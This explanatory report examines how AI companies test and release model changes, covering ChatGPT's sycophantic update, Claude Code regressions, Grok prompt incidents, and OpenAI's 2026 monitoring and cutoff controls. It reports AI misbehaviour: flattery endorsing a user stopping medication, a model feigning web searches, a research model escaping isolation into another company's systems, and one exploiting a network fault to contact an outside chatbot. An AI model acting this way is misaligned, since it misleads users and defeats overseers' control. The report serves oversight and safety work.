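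Audits can provide some of the missing evidence if experts judge a random sample of projects without first seeing the automated decision. Suppose Meta automates 20,000 reviews a year and the experts agree with all 300 decisions they check. The error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 200 wrong decisions a year. As in the refund shop's trial of Claude Approvals, the experts and the system could also overlook the same harm, so Meta should test the system on old projects that later caused known harm.

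## OpenAI, April 2025: a ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI withdrew the update within five days. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it.

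The harm from a flattering answer, like that from a mistaken product review at Meta, is hard to count, because nothing crashes and the user may be delighted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication and got a reply that began, "I am so proud of you". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare fault could affect many people.

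### The checks before launch

The update changed GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI builds such an update by making many small adjustments to the model's training, testing each one separately and combining them into one candidate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check on the candidate.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision |
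|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | A rough measure of how useful the model would be |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Advice based on judgement |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
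| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Evidence of how users responded |

An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results.

OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that they could stop a release. But it used some of them, the tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), mostly to track progress over time. The blocking tests mainly covered deliberate misuse of the model, whereas sycophancy harms people who use it in good faith.

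No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI knew about the risk. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot.

### How several improvements combined into a fault

In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts and several reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

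In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and user ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while a new signal gives them 5 and 9. If the new signal has a weight of 20%, the candid answer still wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If engineers then add a second new signal with the same scores and weight, the main signal's share falls to 60% and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Each new signal would look harmless if tested alone, because the candid answer would still win.

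OpenAI tested the combined model, much as the Claude Code team's merge queue tests combined code. The tests missed the problem because none of them measured the behaviour that went wrong.

The A/B test was also poor evidence on this point. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn good ratings of this kind. Good ratings therefore partly showed that the training had worked. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely but would have shown no more about whether the advice was honest. OpenAI later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user praised for a bad business plan may give the response a thumbs-up and regret following the plan months later.

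An A/B test also cannot easily reveal a fault that both versions share. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025, before the update, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the earlier version was already too eager to please, comparing the update with it would have understated the problem, and returning to it would have solved only part of the problem.

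The refund shop could make the same mistake with its new prompt wording. Customers will probably rate the agent more highly if it pays refunds that the policy forbids, so an A/B test of customer satisfaction would favour "look for a way to help" because it leads the agent to pay them. To get a useful result, the shop would have to count forbidden refunds in both groups.

### The decision to launch

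Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified withholding an update with good scores. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

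Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By this account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI's own staff warned it and it trusted the metrics instead.

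The automated evidence was not enough to justify releasing this update. Because people made the release decision, the case doesn't show what happens without a human decision. A pipeline that promoted changes on the same scores would presumably have shipped the update too, without anyone having to consider the testers' doubts. The case is also a warning about human review, because a reviewer who defers to good scores adds little protection.

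The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). That is fair for this launch, but it doesn't mean a tester's unease should always stop a release. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well.

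Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers sense something wrong with 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to eight faulty ones and 27 sound ones. Giving testers a veto would block more than three sound updates for each faulty one.

A company could delay the update for a few days to test whether the objection is right. The testers could collect the conversations that felt wrong, and engineers could write a hundred similar ones in which a user proposes something unwise. Running the old and new models on these would show whether the new one gave more unearned praise. The delay would do OpenAI little harm compared with the harm that a flattering model could do to its users.

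### From rollout to rollback

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Started the rollout |
| Friday 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Monitored early use, feedback and internal signals |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | Started a full rollback to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | Finished the rollback after about 24 hours |

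The two days of monitoring came after the rollout was complete. If OpenAI had kept the update at 1% of users for those days, it could have limited the harm and still learned from about five million people a week. But it would have needed to read their complaints as well as their ratings, because the ratings in the A/B test had looked good.

Users noticed quickly, and The Decoder (2025) reported a wave of complaints on social media about ChatGPT's tendency to agree with people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it proactively, so some users would have had no reason to connect the odd answers with a new version.

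OpenAI first edited ChatGPT's prompt, the sort of change that AWS's rules might place in the lowest risk tier. OpenAI says the edit quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Neither fix could undo what people had already done on ChatGPT's advice, such as stopping a medicine.

### What OpenAI promised to change

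After the rollback, OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good.
- Spot checks would carry more weight in the final decision.
- The release process would include tests for sycophancy, and OpenAI would improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
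- In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its launch.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's commitment on blocking launches matters most, because it lets a well-founded human objection stop a launch even if no score supports it. It also makes releases depend more on people. OpenAI did not conclude that better automated tests alone would have been enough.

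OpenAI also said it would change how it used feedback, weighting users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This could correct the cause of the fault as well as make it easier to detect. It is hard to do because users give a thumbs-up within seconds, while evidence that advice was bad may take months to appear, if it appears at all.

### OpenAI's release reviews in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a more formal process for its most advanced models, which move from research to use by staff and then to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it enters the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

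During research, OpenAI monitors the model and keeps it cut off from the internet, because the company can't yet rely on the model's training to prevent harm. Staff use is riskier because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before staff use begins, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of employees' coding work. For its Astra model, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider staff use. This evaluation tests whether the model acts as its developers intend.

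Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks, and outside groups test the most capable models. OpenAI also re-examines the warnings its monitors raised while staff were using the models. An internal safety advisory group can check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside groups evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

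OpenAI wants to base its decisions on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks, similar to those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. A safety case could have exposed the gap in April 2025 if it had required someone to explain why a model that users liked was also giving sound advice. It would not have helped if it had covered only the risks OpenAI already measured.

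OpenAI strengthened these controls after one of its research models escaped isolation in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The controls therefore mainly target dangerous actions and misuse. OpenAI (2026) also describes its Preparedness Framework, the basis of its formal risk management, as a way to manage the most serious risks. A small update that makes a released model more flattering could get less scrutiny, so the 2025 promise to block launches over problems in ordinary behaviour still matters.

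OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Even with this faster cutoff, someone still has to recognise the problem and give the order, which took OpenAI most of a weekend in the sycophancy case.

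### Whether a sycophancy test would catch the next fault

A sycophancy test would help OpenAI avoid repeating this fault, which remains a risk as long as user ratings influence training. But it would do little to catch a fault that nobody had thought to measure. OpenAI's later models had two such faults, one mostly comic and one more serious.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but no drop in test scores had revealed the change. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to investigate them.

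The cause was again a reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model to write in an optional "Nerdy" style, and the signal for that style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as other answers. The mentions also became more common in other styles, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it also overused goblins, and rolling back the earlier model would not have fixed that.

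The more serious fault, "calculator hacking", also appeared in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Tests for flattery or goblins would not have detected this.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for OpenAI to look for such faults without naming them in advance. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and model judges estimate how common the known kinds are. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but the researchers ran it afterwards, and one fairly common fault is limited evidence that the method would find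 others.

The method also predicted whether known faults would become more or less common. Among faults whose rate changed by at least half, it got the direction right 84% of the time. On the subset that the researchers could also test with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. Its estimates of how often a fault would occur were less reliable. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

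Replaying conversations might well have exposed the sycophancy of April 2025. Users noticed the fault within days, so it was common enough that a modest sample should have contained many examples. But the judge would have had to treat warm praise as a possible fault, and it might not have done so if it favored agreeable answers, as users did. Replaying also generates only one new reply in each conversation, so it could miss harm that builds up as a model encourages someone over several weeks.

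Finding rare faults requires far larger samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a tester needs a sample of about three divided by the fault's rate. A fault that occurs in one reply in 10,000 requires about 30,000 replies, and one that occurs in one in ten million requires about 30 million. The tester must still recognise the fault when it appears.

Limited use by staff is another way to find unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees' use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and later restored limited access. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Staff also spotted the goblins in GPT-5.5 as soon as they began testing it on coding work.

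As with Claude Code, employees may miss faults that mainly affect other kinds of user. OpenAI admitted after the rollback it had not given enough attention to people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. An engineer would probably recognise empty praise more easily than someone in distress would.

When the refund shop compares its old and new wording, it could replay last month's conversations and, besides comparing refunds, have an employee read the replies that differ most. The employee might notice that the new agent promises delivery dates it has no data for, even though no test covers delivery dates. The shop could then add a test for such promises, but it should keep reading samples from later changes, because the next fault may be unrelated to delivery.

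## Claude Code, March and April 2026: three regressions that passed the checks

Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic released three changes that passed its checks but made Claude Code worse. On 23 April, it explained what went wrong and why in a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Time in use | What the checks had shown | How the fault came to light |
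|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (34 days), longer for some subscribers | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Users complained |
| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | No fault | Users complained, and engineers then needed over a week to find the cause |
| Limit on reply length | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | No regression | Anthropic ran more evaluations while investigating the complaints |

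These changes altered the harness and the settings it sends to the model, but not the model, so a company that had fixed its model version could still receive all three. The problems also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic's API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was not affected.

### A trade-off that users rejected

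Claude reasons in text before it acts, and an effort setting controls how much. More reasoning usually improves the result, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

In Anthropic's tests, medium effort showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a dialog inside the product. The release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, described medium as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

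The evaluation detected the loss. People decided it was worth accepting, but many users disagreed. An average over all tasks can hide how much a change harms users with the hardest work. Suppose medium effort leaves the success rate unchanged on nine tasks in ten but lowers it from 70% to 50% on the remaining hard tasks. The average falls by only two points, but a developer who uses the agent only for those hard tasks sees a drop of 20 points.

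As complaints came in, Anthropic added a notice at startup, a visible effort selector and a keyword that requested high effort for one turn. Most users stayed on medium, but this is weak evidence that they were content, since people often leave defaults alone. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, pointed out on Hacker News that the dialog had let users opt out. A developer in the same discussion had not known about the change until the output became much worse, and lost about a day repairing the results.

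The postmortem says high effort returned as the default on 7 April, but Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that that day's release covered only some customers, mainly businesses and people who pay through the API or a cloud platform. The notes for 20 to 24 April list high effort as the new default for Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. A Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6 could therefore have had the lower default for about seven weeks.

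An automated gate could have enforced a limit on the loss, such as two points, but somebody would still have had to choose the limit, and would have to choose again with each new model. Opus 4.8 arrived in Claude Code in May with high effort as its default (Anthropic, 2026), while Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives medium as the API default for that later model.

### A saving that erased the agent's reasoning

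Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. To avoid processing the same text every time, Anthropic caches a processed copy and deletes it after a period of inactivity. If a user returns to a conversation after an hour, the model has to process all of it again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Cherny's extreme example of a conversation with 900,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), where a single message after a break could use up a significant part of a user's limit.

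On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change to make these returns cheaper. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once. A coding error left the instruction on, so each later request in that session made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. Without a record of why it had chosen its approach, the agent repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

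The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. Each request removed more of the earlier text, so what remained no longer matched the cached copy and Anthropic had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff. A test of this feature could easily have missed the error, because the correct and faulty versions both drop the old reasoning on the first request after the break and differ only on the next one. A test that moved the clock forward an hour would have to send at least two messages to catch the error.

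Some customers routinely worked in sessions with long breaks, which Anthropic calls a "corner case". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open when he wrote and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A team could avoid this mistake by measuring how long its users' sessions last and how often they pause, then building test cases with the same mix of lengths and pauses.

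### The reviewers who missed the bug

The caching bug is direct evidence that human approval can fail on the kind of change it exists to check. More than one person or program reviewed the code, and the bug still reached users. But a postmortem covers only the faults that got through, so it can't show how many others the same reviewers stopped that month.

During the investigation, Anthropic reran its AI reviewer on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. Given the other code repositories needed to understand the change, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The bug arose from the interaction between the API, the model's reasoning feature and the part of Claude Code that manages the conversation, so a reviewer who read the code for only one of them could find nothing wrong. This is probably why the extra code mattered.

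The same thing could happen in the refund shop. Suppose the agent's code resends a refund request whenever the payment service is slow to respond, and the payment service treats each request as a new refund. Each piece of code looks reasonable, but together they pay the customer twice. A second colleague who reads only the agent's code is unlikely to catch the problem, but one who also knows the payment service might.

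The back-test is encouraging for AI review, though it covers only one bug. Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran each model, whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra repositories, or how often that model flags harmless changes. The investigators also knew which pull requests to examine. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the change shipped, so customers could not have used it to review the change in time. The back-test suggests that two versions of Claude can miss different bugs, which slightly weakens paddo's objection to a process in which every reviewer is Claude. It also suggests that when a better model comes out, a company should use it to review recent changes again.

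### One line in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the revised prompt internally for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and shipped it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

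During the investigation, Anthropic used ablation to look for harmful instructions. In an ablation, engineers remove one line of the prompt and rerun the evaluations. If the scores are higher than those for the full prompt, the line was probably harmful. Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations than before the launch, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

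An agent's text between tool calls becomes part of its input for the next step, so limiting the length of that text can affect more than style. If the agent has only 25 words to note what it found in a file and what it still has to check, it may leave out something it needs later. Anthropic hasn't established that this was the mechanism.

The 3% figure is fairly thin evidence. Anthropic doesn't give the number of test cases or say whether 3% means percentage points, and Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of this size between identical runs of the same agent. Ablation makes chance findings more likely because it involves so many comparisons. If the refund agent's prompt had 30 lines and the shop removed each line in turn, running ten evaluations each time, it would make 300 comparisons. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 15 would show a difference by luck alone. The drop in Anthropic's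 evaluation appeared for two models, so luck is a less likely explanation. Removing the line also had little downside, mainly longer replies, so Anthropic was right not to wait for stronger proof.

Removing one line at a time can also miss faults. According to the postmortem, the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Suppose two lines tell an agent to be brief. Removing either one may change little because the other still applies, and engineers could wrongly conclude that both are harmless. Testing the removal of every pair of lines in a 30-line prompt would take 435 versions.

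InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that brevity instructions remained in the prompt after Anthropic removed the length limit. The phrases the user quotes differ from that limit, so they may have been other instructions with a similar aim. InfoQ treats the user's success with a workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression without a controlled comparison can't confirm it.

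### How a tier scheme would have classed the line

AWS lets minor wording edits ship on automated checks alone. An engineer could easily have put the length limit in that tier, because it affected how much the agent wrote and not what it could do. The limit would then have shipped, since the evaluations showed no regression.

AWS reserves the lowest tier for edits that can't materially change behaviour, and this line was meant to change the length of every message, so a stricter engineer would have sent it to a colleague for review. The colleague would have seen a sensible instruction, several weeks of internal testing and good scores, and would probably have approved it. The higher tier would therefore have made little difference unless it also determined which evaluations had to run. A company that uses tiers should require broader tests as well as more approvers in the higher ones.

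The other two changes don't fit the scheme any better. The effort default is a model setting, which AWS would send to peer review, but Anthropic's staff already knew about the loss and accepted it. The caching change was ordinary code meant to save tokens, and reviewers had already approved it.

The refund shop's 80-word cap on replies could pass the automated checks in any tier if the test cases record whether each refund was correct but not whether the reply gave the deadline.

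### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and finished in late April. The investigation took that long partly because the changes overlapped. Each affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. From 26 March to 7 April, a developer who had restored high effort would have solved one problem but still run into the other after every long break.

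Cherny's public explanations show how hard it was to separate the causes. On 6 April, Cherny named two changes that could have reduced the model's reasoning: the change to the default effort level, and the introduction on 9 February of adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Users who wanted more reasoning could raise the effort level. Later, Cherny read five transcripts from one user and found that every request had already used high effort. The model had invented facts on turns where it produced no reasoning, so Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. The user did so and soon reported similarly poor results.

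The postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an unsigned blog post, suggests that the caching bug or the lower effort default could explain what users had seen, or that the adaptive thinking theory failed on closer inspection. Either way, the advised settings changes could not have fixed the caching bug.

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of Claude Code reproduced the reported problems. Many staff used an internal version with features under test. An experiment in how that version queued messages made the caching bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how reasoning was displayed hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public version.

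User feedback was also noisy. A coding agent gets complaints every day, and users can mistake a run of bad luck for a decline. Suppose Claude Code normally received 400 complaints a day, give or take 50, and 20 of them were about resumed sessions. A bug that doubled complaints about resumed sessions would raise the total to 420, which is within the normal range. The rise from 20 to 40 would stand out within days if those complaints were counted separately. To do that, a team has to record the version, settings and kind of session for each complaint.

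Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's first replies implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, which left some customers feeling "gaslit". Others suspected the company of rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic denies that it ever degrades its models on purpose, and its statement to Fortune cited the specific technical causes in the postmortem. Anthropic also says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible, so a company that tells such users to adjust their settings risks losing its best source of evidence.

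Some reports did contain clues. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), published nine days before the postmortem, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found the agent careless and repetitive even with effort set to maximum. The medium default therefore could not have caused his complaint.

### An outside audit of session logs

The most detailed complaint came from users who had kept their logs. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". The accompanying analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

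| Period | Files read for each edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The agent had stopped studying code before changing it. The dates fit Anthropic's three causes poorly, although InfoQ considers the symptoms closely aligned with them. Most of the fall had happened by the middle period, and 19 of that period's 23 days came before Anthropic lowered the default effort level. The logs also end six days after the caching bug began and two weeks before the length limit was added. The audit is therefore good evidence that something changed in this team's sessions, but not that the postmortem explains all of it. Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better, although that alone doesn't show that it was the cause.

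The audit has other weaknesses:

- The logs come from one developer's projects, and most of the January records are missing. The first period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the last.
- The developer went from between one and three sessions at once in February to ten or more in March, across more projects, so the work itself changed.
- Claude wrote the report. It had to estimate the length of hidden reasoning from another field in the logs, although the two had matched closely where both were visible.
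- A script that caught the agent stopping early or avoiding responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the developer built it in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero means little.

The report's main accusation was that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning and concealed the cut by hiding the text. bcherny replied that hiding the text changed only the display. The logs can't show who was right, because a fall in reasoning at about the time the text disappeared doesn't show that one caused the other.

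The measurements are still a useful model for monitoring. A company can calculate the number of files an agent reads for each edit in every live session, without stored test cases or a model judge. If Anthropic had compared this figure between users with and without each change, it might have detected the regressions earlier than it could from complaints. The refund shop could track how often its agent pays a refund without first looking up the policy.

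### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic announced several changes to its process:

- Every edit to Claude Code's system prompt goes through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers continue to run ablations. New tools make prompt edits easier to review and audit.
- An instruction written for one model should apply only to that model. The length limit was a response to Opus 4.7's habits, but it also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
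- Any change that could reduce intelligence gets a soak period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- More staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- The AI reviewer can read other repositories that a change depends on.

Most of these measures are better tests or slower releases, and none adds a required human approval. That is reasonable for these faults, because people had knowingly accepted one and missed another.

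The evaluations for each model address the length limit most directly, because a broader set of evaluations exposed it. They would not have prevented the lower effort default, because Anthropic already knew its drawbacks. A gradual rollout might have prevented it. If 5% of users had received medium effort first, Anthropic could have compared their complaints with everyone else's and seen how many switched back. Users began to complain soon after the launch, so a soak period of a week or two would probably have been enough.

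A gradual rollout could also have exposed the caching bug, as long as the team compared token use in resumed sessions. If a change that should lower token use raises it, that is a clear warning, and the team can spot it without judging the quality of the code. However, the rule covers only changes that could reduce intelligence, and an engineer might have seen this one as just a way to use fewer tokens. As under the AWS tiers, someone still has to classify the change correctly.

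The length limit would have been much harder to catch this way, because detecting a 3% drop on one evaluation can take thousands of test runs, and live users don't score their sessions. The limit had also spent weeks in internal testing before its release. A longer soak period would have helped only if someone had also measured the agent's coding more broadly.

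## xAI and Amazon: human checks added after changes went wrong

Anthropic responded to its three regressions mainly with broader tests and slower releases. Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also added human checks after changes went wrong. Such checks help only if every change has to go through them, and both companies had trouble with changes that didn't.

### Grok, May 2025: a prompt edit that avoided review

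xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people who mention it on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt it uses there to make it "provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours that Wednesday, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, including a baseball player's statistics.

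xAI reversed the edit and called it unauthorised. The company admitted that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It did not explain how. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February, so the weakness may have existed for months.

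A reviewer would probably have stopped this edit, since xAI said it broke company policy. A basic automated test probably would have too, because a few dozen ordinary questions should have produced some answers about South Africa. But neither check could have caught an edit that bypassed it.

Harmful changes that skip review need a different fix from those a reviewer misses. Suppose the refund shop makes 20 harmful changes a year, four of them skip review, and its reviewer stops 80% of the rest. About seven reach customers. Adding a second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would cut that to between four and five. If the shop instead made sure the first reviewer saw all 20, only four would reach customers, and the shop would spend much less time on reviews than it would with two reviewers.

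To do this, the shop could let only its release program write to the live prompt. A scheduled job could also compare the live prompt with the last approved version every few minutes and raise an alarm if they differ. At xAI, such a job could have caught the May edit without analysing its content. The shop would still need an emergency route, because a quick prompt edit can reduce harm, as it did after OpenAI's update made its model flatter users. Each use of that route should alert a second person, who reviews the edit afterwards.

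### Grok, July 2025: old instructions that came back

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot on X. The update unexpectedly restored retired instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

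The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot. The company then removed the old code and restructured the system. In its apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the cause was independent of the language model behind Grok.

Musk's comments suggest other causes. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, Maginative reports, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem by using the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI also removed a directive from the system prompt on 8 July.

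These explanations can all be partly right. The retired instructions may have triggered a tendency the model already had. If so, deleting them removed the trigger but not the tendency. A reviewer who read only the instructions would have had to guess how this model would respond to them.

Pausing the bot didn't end the problem either. In a 15 July notice quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that its newer model, Grok 4, had no surname, so it searched the web when someone asked for one and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had to change the prompts again. An agent that searches the web can find pages about its own past failures, and a rollback doesn't remove them.

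### Whether the May remedies could have stopped the July incident

After the May incident, xAI announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts, which it put on GitHub.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).
- It would set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock (SpaceDaily).

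Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but it doesn't stop one from reaching users. Outsiders also see only the text xAI chooses to publish. In July the instructions came back through code, so the published prompt could have looked normal while Grok received different instructions.

The checks on employees fit the May incident well. They would have covered the July update only if xAI applied them to the code that assembles Grok's input as well as to the prompt. xAI hasn't said whether anyone reviewed that update, so it may have had no reviewer or one who saw nothing wrong.

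A careful reviewer could easily have missed the problem. Suppose the refund shop has a file of old instructions from a Christmas sale, one of which tells the agent to refund any late parcel without proof. An engineer tidies the code that builds the prompt, and the change makes the program load the old file again. The diff shows a few changed lines of code but not the Christmas instruction, because nobody has edited that file. The shop could catch this with a program that prints everything the model receives in a few sample conversations, before and after the change, and shows the reviewer the differences.

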